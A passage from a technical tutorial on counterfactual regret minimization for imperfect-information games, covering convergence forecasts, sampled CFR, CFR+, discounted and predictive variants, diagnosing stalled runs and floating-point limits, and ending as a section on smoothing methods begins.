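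The run itself gives a more useful forecast. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the gap against the number of iterations is often close to a straight line. If its slope is $-s$, each further digit of precision multiplies the number of iterations by $10^{1/s}$. A slope of −1/2 is the 1/√T rate, at which each digit takes 100 times as many iterations. Suppose a run with this slope has reached a gap of 0.01 after 1,000 iterations at 0.397 milliseconds each.

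| Target gap | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 40 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 10 million | 66 minutes |
| 0.00001 | 1 billion | 4.6 days |
| 0.000001 | 100 billion | 15 months |

The last rows are very slow, which is easy to overlook because the first ones look quick. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that in practice users usually stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations.

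The 2007 poker run had a steeper slope. Its exploitability fell from just under 13 thousandths of a small bet after 200 million iterations to 2.2 thousandths after two billion. Ten times as many iterations thus reduced the error by a factor of slightly less than six, a slope of about −0.77. At that rate, reducing the error by another factor of ten would take about 20 times as many iterations. The two billion iterations took almost 14 days on four processors, so this would have taken about nine months. A forecast from two points is rough, and a slope measured early in a run may not last.

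### Why early strategies fade slowly

A plain average converges slowly even if the solver finds the exact equilibrium almost at once. Suppose both players in the 3×3 game play uniformly in round 1 and play the exact equilibrium in every later round. After T rounds, the average strategies still give round 1 a weight of 1/T, and their gap is 7/(3T). The gap takes 2.3 million rounds to fall to one millionth. Nguyen and colleagues note that 1/T is the best rate any method can guarantee for plain averages.

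Giving later strategies more weight makes the early ones' share of the average shrink faster. Returning the latest strategy would avoid the problem altogether, but CFR's convergence guarantee applies only to the average, and the latest strategy may never converge.

Old mistakes also remain in the accumulated regrets and affect the next strategy. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a player with three actions that always pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round the player chooses uniformly and loses about 333,333 on average. The first two actions then have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, so the player chooses each about half the time. The second action's regret grows by only one point per round relative to the first's, so it takes 471,407 rounds before the player chooses the second action every time.

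This number follows from the potential argument. Once the player has stopped choosing the bad action, the sum of the squared regrets hardly changes, so when the first action's regret reaches zero, the second's is about √2 × 333,333, or 471,405. The second action's lead over the first grows by one point per round, so this takes about 471,405 rounds. A mistake that loses ten times as many points would take ten times as long to fade.

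Real games contain similar mistakes. In one poker subgame from the same experiments, the pot holds $500 but each player can lose up to $20,000, so a single bad all-in bet early in the run can affect the regrets long after the player stops making it.

### Monte Carlo CFR

Full sweeps through the tree are impossible in the largest games. Monte Carlo CFR, which Lanctot and colleagues developed, visits only a random part of the tree in each iteration. It divides each payoff by the probability of having sampled it, so the regret updates are correct on average.

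In Kuhn poker, a solver could sample one of the six deals per iteration. In the earlier example, player 1 holds a Queen and faces a bet, and both players choose actions by coin toss. The sampled regret for calling is 3/4 if the deal is Queen–Jack and −1/4 if it is Queen–King, and the other four deals give no update. The average over the six deals is 1/12, the same as in the full calculation, but individual values are up to nine times as large.

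Lanctot and colleagues proposed two sampling schemes that work in any game of this kind. Outcome sampling plays a single hand and updates only the information sets it reaches. External sampling chooses the moves of chance and the opponent at random but tries all of the player's own actions. In games where both players make about equally many decisions, the number of histories external sampling visits per iteration is roughly the square root of the total.

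Their measurements show how much cheaper an iteration becomes:

| Game | Histories | Full iteration | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker, 500 cards | 22 million | 28 seconds | 99 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| Goofspiel, 7 cards (a bidding game) | 98 million | 110 seconds | 150 milliseconds | 150 microseconds |
| Tic-tac-toe with hidden moves | 70 million | 38 seconds | 70 milliseconds | 62 microseconds |

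Sampling adds noise. With 95% confidence, external sampling's bound on a player's regret is about 7.3 times the bound for full CFR, so it needs about 54 times as many iterations for the same guarantee. In the 500-card game, each iteration takes 280,000 times less computation, so external sampling still needs far less computation in total. The bound for outcome sampling is weaker because it also contains the inverse of the smallest probability of sampling any ending of the game, and that probability can be tiny in a large game.

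In the Goofspiel experiment, both sampling schemes brought the gap below 0.5 after visiting a few million nodes, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling also beat CFR by a wide margin in every other game except tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, where its lead was small and outcome sampling was slower than CFR.

These gains apply to the first digits of precision. Sampling leaves the guaranteed rate at 1/√T, and the random errors in an average also shrink only as 1/√T. An unsampled method has no such noise, so it can beat its worst-case bound by a wide margin as the strategies stabilise. Results for CFR+ are consistent with this. Its changes greatly speed up unsampled CFR, but Brown and Sandholm report that they do not improve Monte Carlo CFR.

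Large poker programs have therefore used both sampled and unsampled methods. Libratus and Pluribus, which beat professional players at no-limit hold'em, computed a strategy for the whole game in advance with Monte Carlo CFR, because the tree was too large for even a moderate number of full sweeps. During play they refined this strategy on much smaller subgames with unsampled methods, according to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*.

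## Choosing a faster update rule: CFR+, discounting and prediction

When each iteration sweeps the whole game tree, plain CFR is rarely the fastest update rule. CFR+, described in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014), differs from it by resetting negative regrets to zero, updating the players in turn, and giving later strategies more weight in the average. Later rules also shrink old regrets or add a prediction of the next regret. Most of these changes add only a little arithmetic at each decision, so a run that needs a tenth of the iterations takes about a tenth of the time.

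### Resetting negative regrets

Suppose a player chooses between two actions, A and B. For 100 rounds A pays 1 and B pays 0. Then the payoffs swap, as they can in self-play when the opponent changes strategy. The player starts with equal probabilities and follows regret matching, either plain or with the reset (also called clipping).

| After round | Plain totals (A, B) | Next probability of B | Clipped totals (A, B) | Next probability of B |
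|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, −1/2 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/2, −99.5 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1/2, −98.5 | 0 | 1/2, 1 | 2/3 |
| 102 | 1/2, −97.5 | 0 | 0, 4/3 | 1 |
| 200 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 4/3 | 1 |

After the swap, a player using plain regret matching keeps choosing A for 100 rounds, because B's total regret has to climb back from −99.5. With clipping, the player starts choosing B again after one good round.

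*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proves that, with clipping, the player falls behind any strategy that switches actions up to k − 1 times by at most $k\Delta\sqrt{nT}$. In the example the best such strategy switches once, so k is 2 and the bound after 200 rounds is 40. By then the clipped player has fallen 11/6 points behind that strategy, and the plain player 100.5.

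Clipping also keeps the ordinary guarantee, because a clipped total is never smaller than the true regret and the squared-length argument still works for clipped totals.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm showed in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) that plain regret matching and the clipped rule correspond to two standard optimisation methods. Plain regret matching adds up all past regrets and sets negative totals to zero only when computing a strategy. The clipped rule does this after every step, so it reacts more to recent payoffs. Both optimisation methods normally need a step size, but here any step size produces the same strategies because both rules rescale the totals to add up to 1.

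### Updating the players in turn

The simultaneous run on the 3×3 game in the previous section shows how updating both players at once can go wrong. After round 1, the column player moved entirely to the third column, the best choice against uniform play. But the row player moved to the third row at the same time, and against that row the third column concedes 1 while the other two concede nothing.

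If the players update in turn, the column player responds to the new row strategy and moves to an equal mix of the first two columns. The row player then mixes again in round 3, instead of round 6 as before, with probabilities 9/20, 9/20 and 1/10.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the usual speed-up from alternation at one to two orders of magnitude and call it largely unexplained. A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction. To test this, they gave the second player the same fresh information in two solvers. One added it to the stored regrets, as alternation does, while the other used it as a prediction for a single round and then discarded it. On a family of 2×2 games, the solver that discarded the information finished with a gap 5 to 154 times larger (median 28.7). They also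 tested three other explanations on 47 matrix games and three small game trees, and none reproduced alternation's behaviour.

The first convergence proof for CFR+ overlooked how alternating updates affect the link between regret and the gap. Burch and colleagues corrected the proof and recovered the original bound.

### Giving later strategies more weight

CFR+ weights the strategy from iteration $t$ in proportion to $t$. In the earlier 3×3 example, where only the first round is off equilibrium, this reduces the number of rounds needed to bring the average's gap down to one millionth from 2.3 million to 2,160. Weights proportional to $t^2$ reduce it to 191.

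The same weights can harm plain regret matching. In the two-action example, B's unweighted regret after 200 rounds is only 1/2, or 0.0025 per round. Weighting each round by its number makes B's late gains count for more than its early losses, which raises the weighted average regret to 0.50. With clipping, the weighted average is below zero. The convergence proof for weighted averages in CFR+ relies on the clipped totals never being negative. Tammelin and colleagues also found that linear weighting made plain CFR slower.

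Stronger weighting does not always help CFR+ either. Brown and Sandholm saw faster convergence with $t^2$ than with $t$, but Farina and colleagues found that $t^2$ slowed CFR+ in every game they tried except poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice.

Some users take the latest CFR+ strategy instead of the average. It often approaches an equilibrium, although Tammelin found that it converged slowly in one-card poker with small decks. It has no general convergence guarantee, so the user has to measure its equilibrium gap directly.

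### How much faster CFR+ is in practice

Tammelin compared CFR+ with a version of CFR that also updated the players in turn, so the difference came from clipping and weighting alone. In one-card poker, CFR+ brought exploitability below a thousandth of a bet per hand in less than a tenth of the iterations that CFR needed. The advantage was similar in a no-limit hold'em subgame with three bet sizes.

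Outside poker, Tammelin and colleagues tested a coin-matching game with two actions per player and uneven payoffs, and ten random matrix games with 1,000 actions per player. Exploitability here is half the Nash gap.

| Game | Target exploitability | CFR iterations | CFR+ iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin matching | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random matrices | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random matrices | 0.0001 | over 10,000 | 331 |
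| Random matrices | 0.000001 | | 4,836 |

On the random matrices, CFR+ needed about 15 times as many iterations to gain the last two digits of precision, or just under four times as many per digit. Under the $1/\sqrt{T}$ bound, each digit could take 100 times as many. CFR+ converged faster than $1/T$ in these games, which no theorem predicts.

### The limit hold'em computation

Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets even after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits. With four-byte numbers, the regrets and the average strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues used three measures to fit the computation on their machines:

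- They multiplied every value by a scaling factor and truncated it to an integer. Because clipping leaves many regrets at exactly zero, the results compressed well.
- They sorted similar hands next to each other, so that a program could predict each value from its neighbours and store only the error.
- They used the latest strategy as the solution. The run also computed an average, but it turned out to be more exploitable, so they discarded it.

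Without the average strategy, the compressed data took 10.9 terabytes. The team split the game into 110,565 subgames and spread them over 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration took 61 minutes on average, and the run completed 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days. Doubling the iterations would have taken over two more months.

The truncation also limits precision. Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game with three betting rounds. All the runs progressed identically for the first 100 iterations, but those with the coarsest numbers then fell behind, and four failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. A solver that aims for a much smaller gap needs finer numbers and therefore more storage.

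### Discounting old regrets

CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero but does not discount positive ones. In the earlier example with payoffs 0, 1 and −1,000,000, it therefore needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, the same as plain CFR.

Brown and Sandholm's linear CFR weights iteration $t$ by $t$ in both the regrets and the average, and it needs only 970 iterations. The second action's regret still has to exceed the first's by about 471,405, but this lead now grows by $t$ in iteration $t$. After $T$ iterations it is about $T^2/2$, so it reaches 471,405 after about 970.

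Linear discounting has a cost in long runs. Brown and Sandholm found that linear CFR was far ahead of CFR+ early on in games with costly mistakes, but appeared to fall behind it eventually. They therefore introduced discounted CFR (DCFR), a family with three parameters. On iteration $t$, it multiplies

- positive accumulated regrets by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$,
- negative accumulated regrets by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$,
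- the running sum for the average strategy by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$.

They recommend α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2. The table shows how these values compare with the other rules.

| Rule | Multiplier for positive regrets | Multiplier for negative regrets | Weight of strategy $t$ in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+ | 1 | 0 | $t$ or $t^2$ |
| Linear CFR | $t/(t+1)$ | $t/(t+1)$ | $t$ |
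| DCFR | $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$ | 1/2 | $t^2$ |

**α = 1.5** discounts positive regrets heavily at first and then hardly at all. The multiplier is 1/2 in iteration 1 and 0.999 in iteration 100. The product of all the multipliers over an endless run is about 0.11, so a regret from the first iteration always keeps at least about 11% of its size. In the million-point example, DCFR needs roughly 50,000 iterations, about a ninth as many as CFR+ but about fifty times as many as linear CFR.

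**β = 0** halves negative regrets in every iteration. In the two-action example, B's total settles near −2 during the first 100 rounds, and two good rounds bring it back above zero, nearly as quickly as with clipping. Setting negative regrets to zero usually worked just as well in the experiments, but in rare cases exploitability jumped and took many iterations to recover.

**γ = 2** weights the strategies by $t^2$.

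Brown and Sandholm tested these rules on four no-limit hold'em subgames from Libratus's play and on a five-card version of Goofspiel. They ran the poker subgames for 32,768 iterations and Goofspiel for 8,192. DCFR matched or beat CFR+ in every game, usually by a factor of two or three in poker and by almost nothing in Goofspiel. Linear CFR did best in the two subgames with a $500 pot, where a bad all-in bet is very expensive. Combining linear discounting with clipping did worse than either alone.

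The choice of β also affects pruning, which saves time by temporarily skipping actions with very negative regrets. Under CFR+ and standard DCFR, no regret becomes very negative, so pruning works poorly. Setting β to 0.5 lets the regrets of bad actions keep falling. This barely slowed convergence in the hold'em subgames but noticeably slowed it in Goofspiel.

Discounting also helps sampled runs of CFR, but the changes in CFR+ do not. Brown and Sandholm divided a Monte Carlo CFR run into periods of ten million visited nodes. After period $n$ they multiplied all regrets and strategy sums by $n/(n+1)$. This beat ordinary Monte Carlo CFR in both subgames they tried, more clearly in the one where mistakes lose more.

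### Predicting the next regret

Predictive CFR+ (PCFR+) uses the last iteration's payoffs to predict the next iteration's. At each decision it adds the predicted regrets to the clipped totals, sets any negative sums to zero, and plays each action in proportion to its result. When the real payoffs arrive, it discards the prediction and adds the actual regrets to the stored totals. In the two-action example, the player chooses B with probability 4/5 in the round after the swap, compared with 2/3 under clipping alone.

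Farina and colleagues proved that the regret at a single decision depends on the quality of the forecasts. If $r_t$ is the actual regret vector in round $t$ and $\hat r_t$ the predicted one, then

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert r_t - \hat r_t \rVert^2}$$

If the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the sum and the regret stay bounded, so the gap of the average strategies in a matrix game falls as $1/T$. If the error stays constant, the sum grows in proportion to $T$ and the regret bound again grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The proof does not guarantee that self-play makes the payoffs predictable.

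They tested PCFR+ on 18 games against CFR+, linear CFR and DCFR. PCFR+ used alternating updates and $t^2$ weights, and its iterations cost almost exactly the same as those of the other rules. The results depended heavily on the game:

| Game | Result for PCFR+ |
|---|---|
| Battleship, pursuit-evasion | gap smaller by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude after 500 iterations, and by about 10 after 2,000 |
| Goofspiel | gap smaller by half to one order of magnitude |
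| Liar's Dice | about level with DCFR |
| Kuhn poker | fastest of the four |
| Leduc poker | slightly faster than CFR+, slower than DCFR |
| No-limit hold'em endgame | about level with CFR+, slower than DCFR |

The forecasts were much more accurate in some games than in others. In Battleship and pursuit-evasion, the errors soon became extremely small. The average prediction error was about 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel but about 10⁻³ in the hold'em endgame, where prediction helped little. With $t^2$ weights, CFR+ was slightly faster than PCFR+ on Leduc poker and the endgame.

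DCFR's performance also depended on the game. It was the fastest rule on Leduc poker and the hold'em endgame, but in the other games it at best matched CFR+ and often did worse. A benchmark containing only poker would therefore favour DCFR.

### Tuned schedules and newer rules

Brown and Sandholm found that the best values of α, β and γ differed from game to game. They chose 1.5, 0 and 2 because these worked consistently well, but tuning the values or changing them during a run can bring further gains. Zhang and colleagues note that better averaging weights also speed up the predictive rule. Other researchers have applied prediction to discounted regrets, and Li and Huang mention a 2026 variant that adapts its step sizes to stay stable when the forecasts are poor.

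Qi (2023), in *Sync Pure Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Incomplete Information Extensive Form Games*, replaced regret matching with a simpler rule, in which the player takes the single action with the highest accumulated payoff at every information set. That action often stays the same for many iterations, so the solver can calculate when the next change will happen and skip straight to it. On Kuhn poker and two versions of Leduc poker, this was about ten times faster than CFR+ over a long enough run, measured by the number of nodes visited. But the solver can skip only until the first change anywhere in the game. In a game with millions of information sets, some action may change in almost every iteration, so the advantage could be much smaller.

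### What the guarantees still allow

None of the standard rules improves on the worst-case rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound for CFR+ is twice as large as the bound for plain CFR, and the bound for DCFR is about six times as large. CFR+ therefore needs four times as many iterations to guarantee the same gap, and DCFR needs about 36 times as many.

PCFR+ can converge as slowly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, even on the 3×3 game. Zhang and colleagues have since designed a predictive rule with a proven $1/T$ rate for matrix games, and in their tests it was at least as fast as the standard predictive rule.

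The speed-ups are therefore empirical, and the easiest way to choose a rule is to try several on the actual game or a smaller version with the same structure. Alternation and clipping are easy to add to an existing solver. According to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), clipping takes one extra statement. DCFR and PCFR+ need only slightly more code.

The comparison should include the slope of each run as well as its current gap. Suppose that after 1,000 iterations one rule has a gap of 0.002 and a slope of −1/2, while another has a gap of 0.01 and a slope of −1. The first rule's gap is five times smaller, but the second rule catches up at iteration 25,000, when both gaps are 0.0004. To reach a gap of 0.00001, the first needs 40 million iterations and the second needs one million. These forecasts assume that the slopes stay constant.

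## Recognising a stalled run and finding the cause

Suppose a run reaches a gap of 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 iterations with a slope of −1. At that slope, it would reach 10⁻⁶ after one million iterations. If the slope flattens to −1/2 after the first 10,000, the run would need 100 million. At 0.397 milliseconds per iteration, that is 11 hours instead of under seven minutes.

The curve can flatten for several reasons, and they need different remedies. More precise arithmetic can fix a run limited by rounding errors, where a better update rule would not help, but it won't speed up a rule that converges slowly.

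### Reading the gap curve

The slope between iterations $T_1$ and $T_2$, with gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, is

$$\frac{\log(g_2/g_1)}{\log(T_2/T_1)}$$

The two points should be at least a factor of ten apart in iteration count, because the gap often fluctuates between iterations and a slow decline is hard to see over a short stretch. At a slope of −1/2, a solver that prints the gap every thousand iterations shows a change of only 0.05% per line around the millionth iteration.

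| Shape on logarithmic axes | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | steady convergence | forecast from the slope |
| Bend to a slope near −1/2 | the players' strategies keep disturbing each other | a different update rule |
| Flat stretch in the latest strategy's gap, then a drop | large old regrets | clipping or discounting |
| Flat and jagged | rounding errors | more precise arithmetic |

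Quadrupling the number of iterations halves the gap if the slope is −1/2, whereas at a numerical floor the gap stays level or fluctuates. If that takes too long, the run can be continued from the saved regret and strategy sums in higher-precision arithmetic. If rounding was the limit, the gap starts falling again as new iterations dilute the old errors. Otherwise it follows its earlier trend.

Another test is to run the solver again with every payoff multiplied by three. Regret matching's strategies do not depend on the scale of the payoffs, so without rounding both runs would produce the same ones. If the gap levels off at clearly different heights relative to the payoffs, rounding is responsible. Multiplying by two would not reveal rounding error, because binary arithmetic doubles a number exactly.

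The flat stretch in the third row can be extremely long. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) constructed a game with $m$ actions per player and identical payoffs for both players, in which plain regret matching needs a number of iterations exponential in $m$. As in the earlier two-action example, the player ignores the good action while that action's regret is negative, and clipping avoids the delay. In zero-sum games, the $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee rules out such a stall for the average strategy but not for the latest one.

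### The slow run on the 3×3 game

In a matrix game, CFR+ reduces to clipped regret matching, and PCFR+ to the predictive version of that rule. Both stall on the 3×3 game with rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1), which has a single equilibrium.

In *Regret Matching+*, Farina and colleagues ran the clipped and predictive rules on this game, giving later strategies linearly more weight in the average and using alternating updates for the clipped rule. Both curves bend at about 10,000 iterations, so a user who stopped at 5,000 would have seen no sign of trouble. A line fitted to the last million iterations has a slope of −0.497 for the clipped rule and −0.496 for the predictive one, which means each further digit of precision takes a little over 100 times as many iterations. The slowest slope previously measured for clipped regret matching was −0.74, or about 22 times as many iterations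 per digit. Nobody had previously reported a hard game for the predictive rule.

In the predictive run, the row player's regret stays near zero, while the column player's grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. With simultaneous updates and plain averages, the gap is the sum of the two regrets divided by $T$, so the column player's regret alone keeps the gap shrinking at roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$. The row player's strategy changes rapidly in a repeating pattern, while the column player's barely moves.

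### Why small regrets make a strategy jump

Regret matching divides each accumulated regret by their sum. If the sum is small, a small change in one regret can change the strategy completely.

If the row player is at equilibrium and the column player has moved one percentage point of probability from the first column to the second, as in the opening section, the three rows' regrets for the round are −0.03, 0.03 and 0. The effect of one round of clipped regret matching depends on the sum of the row player's regret totals.

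| Sum of totals | Strategy before | Strategy after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3%, 8.3%, 83.3% | 8.3%, 8.4%, 83.3% |
| 1 | 8.3%, 8.3%, 83.3% | 5.3%, 11.3%, 83.3% |
| 0.01 | 8.3%, 8.3%, 83.3% | 0%, 78.7%, 21.3% |

Farina and colleagues proved a general bound. If a player has $n$ actions, with totals $R_t$ that add up to at least $S$, then

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert \le \frac{\sqrt{n}}{S}\,\lVert R_{t+1} - R_t \rVert$$

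A large jump therefore requires small totals, which mean that the player has little regret. The row player loses almost nothing from the jump in the last row of the table, because each of the player's actions earns between 0.22 and 0.28.

The column player is much worse off. Before the jump, each column conceded 0.25. Afterwards the three columns concede 0, 2.36 and −2.94, while the column player's current mixture concedes 0.27, so the third column's regret rises by 3.2 in one round. The row player may jump back in the next round. Predictions based on the last round's payoffs are then badly wrong, and the bound on the column player's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ again.

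The column player's totals are large by this point, so the column strategy changes slowly. This keeps the row player's payoffs nearly constant and their regrets small, which allows the jumps to continue.

Farina and colleagues also constructed payoffs that make a player's strategy jump in every round. One of two actions always has a payoff of 0, and the other has payoffs of −2, 1, −2, 2, −4, 4 and so on. Under clipped regret matching, the player alternates forever between an equal mix and the action with a payoff of 0. If the payoffs are rescaled so that the largest is 1, neither action's clipped regret total ever exceeds 1, so the player has almost no regret.

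In the slow run of the clipped rule without prediction, one player's regret grows because the rule reacts to payoff changes only after they happen. Jumps are not the cause, since both players' strategies change smoothly.

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of step size. The length of the regret vector acts as an inverse step size. Under the predictive rule this length can shrink, so the steps grow when they should shrink. The researchers suggest this may partly explain why the predictive rule does worse on poker than on other games. Their rule adjusts each prediction so that the length never decreases.

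For such a rule, the length also measures progress. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that near an equilibrium of a matrix game, the squared length grows in each iteration roughly in proportion to the squared Nash gap. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between the growth and the gap was 0.998 on Kuhn poker and 0.997 on Leduc poker. A solver could therefore monitor the gap with 126 times fewer best-response calculations on Kuhn poker, and 64 times fewer on Leduc poker, than if it measured the gap in every iteration.

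With other rules, it helps to log each player's regret and the change in strategy between iterations. If one player's regret is near zero while the other's grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the run probably has the same problem as the 3×3 game.

### Why the latest strategy can circle the equilibrium

The latest strategy is not weighed down by early mistakes, but it can cycle without converging (Li and Huang, 2026, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*).

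Matching pennies is a simple example. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the row player wins one point if the choices match and loses one otherwise. At equilibrium, both play each side half the time. Suppose the row player's regret totals are 12 for heads and 8 for tails, while the column player's are 10 and 10. The row player chooses heads 60% of the time, so the column player shifts towards tails for as long as the row player favours heads. This makes tails more attractive to the row player too. By the time the row player returns to an equal mix, the column player strongly favours tails, so the row player continues past the equal mix and starts to favour tails as well.

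With simultaneous updates, each round also moves the players' regret totals further from the equilibrium. The squared distance of the four totals from (10, 10, 10, 10) is 8 at the start, 8.08 after one round and 8.16 after two. When the equilibrium uses every action, the two players' regrets for a round form a vector at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current totals, so adding them increases the distance. Clipping can move the totals back towards the equilibrium, but the strategies may still circle it. Their average can be close to the equilibrium even when no individual strategy is.

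Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, measured the latest strategy's gap on the 3×3 game. The gap was still around 0.1 after 100,000 iterations for clipped regret matching, with or without alternating updates, and for the predictive rule with simultaneous updates. The predictive rule with alternating updates reached 10⁻¹⁰, the lowest gap they plotted, after about 1,000 iterations, although they knew of no proof that this version converges. Alternating updates are an obvious first thing to try when a predictive run stalls.

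The latest strategy of clipped regret matching provably converges if the game has a strict equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's, so both players play a single action with certainty. A unique equilibrium is not enough, since the latest strategy fails to converge in the 3×3 game even though its equilibrium is unique. Poker equilibria usually involve bluffing at random, so the theorem rarely applies to poker. Earlier work had already found that the latest strategy diverges in rock-paper-scissors.

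The latest strategy often does well in other games. Cai and colleagues wrote Kuhn poker and Goofspiel as matrix games, and every rule except plain clipped regret matching reached a similar gap on both. On 25 random games with 10 and 15 actions, the alternating predictive rule did best, while the simultaneous predictive rule and both clipped rules were far behind. Measuring the latest strategy's gap alongside the average's takes one more best-response calculation each time.

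### Restarting, or cutting off the region near zero

Farina and colleagues proposed two changes to the predictive rule that keep the totals from becoming too small.

The restarting version begins with a total of 1 for every action. Whenever all of a player's totals are at or below 1, it resets them all to 1. The reset does no harm because at that moment the player has no positive regret towards any action since the last reset. With a suitable step size, each player's regret grows at most as $T^{1/4}$, so the gap falls as $T^{-3/4}$, and each further digit of precision takes about 22 times as many iterations. Farina and colleagues could not prove a stronger result because the players restart at different times.

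The other version keeps each player's vector of clipped totals away from zero. If the totals add up to less than 1, the solver replaces them with a nearby vector that adds up to 1. The sum of the two players' regrets then stays below a constant, however long the run, and the gap falls as $1/T$.

The proof bounds each player's regret by a constant, plus a term for changes in that player's payoffs, minus a term for changes in the player's own strategy. A player's payoffs change only when the opponent's strategy changes, so the change terms cancel when the two bounds are added, provided the steps are small enough. The cancellation requires the strategy to change at most in proportion to the totals, which the cut-off guarantees.

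Both versions need a step size, which ordinary regret matching does not. The theorem for the cut-off version assumes payoffs between −1 and 1. For a two-player game with three actions each, it gives a step size of 0.068, or 0.017 in the original payoffs of the 3×3 game. With 1,000 actions each, the step size is about 0.00001. The restarting version's step size also depends on $T$, so the user has to choose the length of the run in advance.

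The experiments used a larger step size of 0.1 and alternating updates, which the theorem does not cover. On the 3×3 game, the stabilised rules were far faster than the ordinary ones, and their slope was about −2. On 30 random games with 30 and 40 actions, however, they only matched the ordinary predictive rule. Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothing slows convergence in practice, because the large, abrupt steps of regret matching help make it fast.

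The results were weaker still on game trees, to which Farina and colleagues extended a related method. Each update in this method uses an estimate of the payoffs it will lead to. The theory required a step size too small to be practical on games with tens of thousands of sequences, and with large steps the estimates often failed to converge. Farina and colleagues instead used a simplified version without the theoretical guarantee and chose the best of three step sizes. It beat predictive CFR on some of the four test games. None of the four was a two-player zero-sum game, so these results are only indirect evidence for two-player poker.

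Cai and colleagues proved that the latest strategy of the cut-off rule does converge to an equilibrium in matrix games. They also added a different kind of restart, which gives a linear convergence rate.

### Rounding errors and the numerical floor

A run that avoids all these problems is eventually limited by the precision of computer arithmetic. Many programs, particularly on graphics processors, use 32-bit (single-precision) numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, compared with about sixteen for standard 64-bit numbers.

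In floating-point arithmetic, adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. A 32-bit counter that goes up by one gets stuck at 16,777,216, as *Performance comparison between C2075 and P100 GPU cards using cosmological correlation functions* (2017) explains, and a 64-bit counter gets stuck at about 9 × 10¹⁵. In CFR with a plain average, the strategy sum of an action that a player always chooses goes up by one per iteration. At the speed Li and Huang measured for their graphics-processor solver, a 32-bit sum would get stuck after less than two hours. Smaller sums would keep growing, so the average would drift away from the strategies the players used.

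Rounding error can stop a run from reaching high precision. Each addition in 32-bit (single-precision) arithmetic can be off by about six parts in 100 million. After a million additions, the relative error is typically around 10⁻⁵ if the errors are random, but it can reach a few percent if they all have the same sign. A gap of 10⁻⁶ may therefore be out of reach in single precision, and more iterations can make the result worse.

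Accumulated regrets have a similar problem. Near a total of 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.00006 apart, so adding a regret smaller than about 0.00003 leaves the total unchanged. If every new regret is that small, the strategy stops changing.

Adding numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, greatly reduces rounding error. According to *On the utility of graphics cards to perform massively parallel simulation* (2009), the error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms. This works well for sums within an iteration, which can cover thousands of histories. The running sums gain only one term per iteration, so it is simpler to store them as 64-bit numbers, although this doubles the memory they use.

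Measuring the gap also adds errors, because the gap is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Near the solution of the 3×3 game, both best-response payoffs are close to 0.25, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1.5 to 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The measured gap can only change in steps of about that size, and it may come out as zero or negative. A true gap is never negative, so a negative reading is clear evidence of rounding. Recalculating the gap of the saved strategies in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether the strategies themselves have reached the floor or only the measurement has.

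Runs in 64-bit arithmetic also reach a floor, but a much lower one. In one of Farina and colleagues' experiments, on a four-player version of Liar's Dice, both methods reached machine precision almost immediately, and their curves are jagged from then on. Differences between curves at that level are noise and cannot be used to rank methods. A flat line in a published plot may also come from how the data were plotted. Cai and colleagues drew every gap below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰ to keep rounding errors out of their plots.

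## Using smoothing methods with a guaranteed 1/T rate

CFR+ and its predictive version can slow to a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ without warning. Smoothing methods, which come from convex optimisation, are proven to converge at a rate of $1/T$ on every game, so each further digit of precision takes at most about ten times as many iterations. In practice they have often been slower than CFR+ on large poker games, at least down to the precision that poker programs need.

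### Kinks in the worst-case payoff

The payoff that a row strategy $x$ guarantees is

$$f(x) = \min_y x^T A y$$

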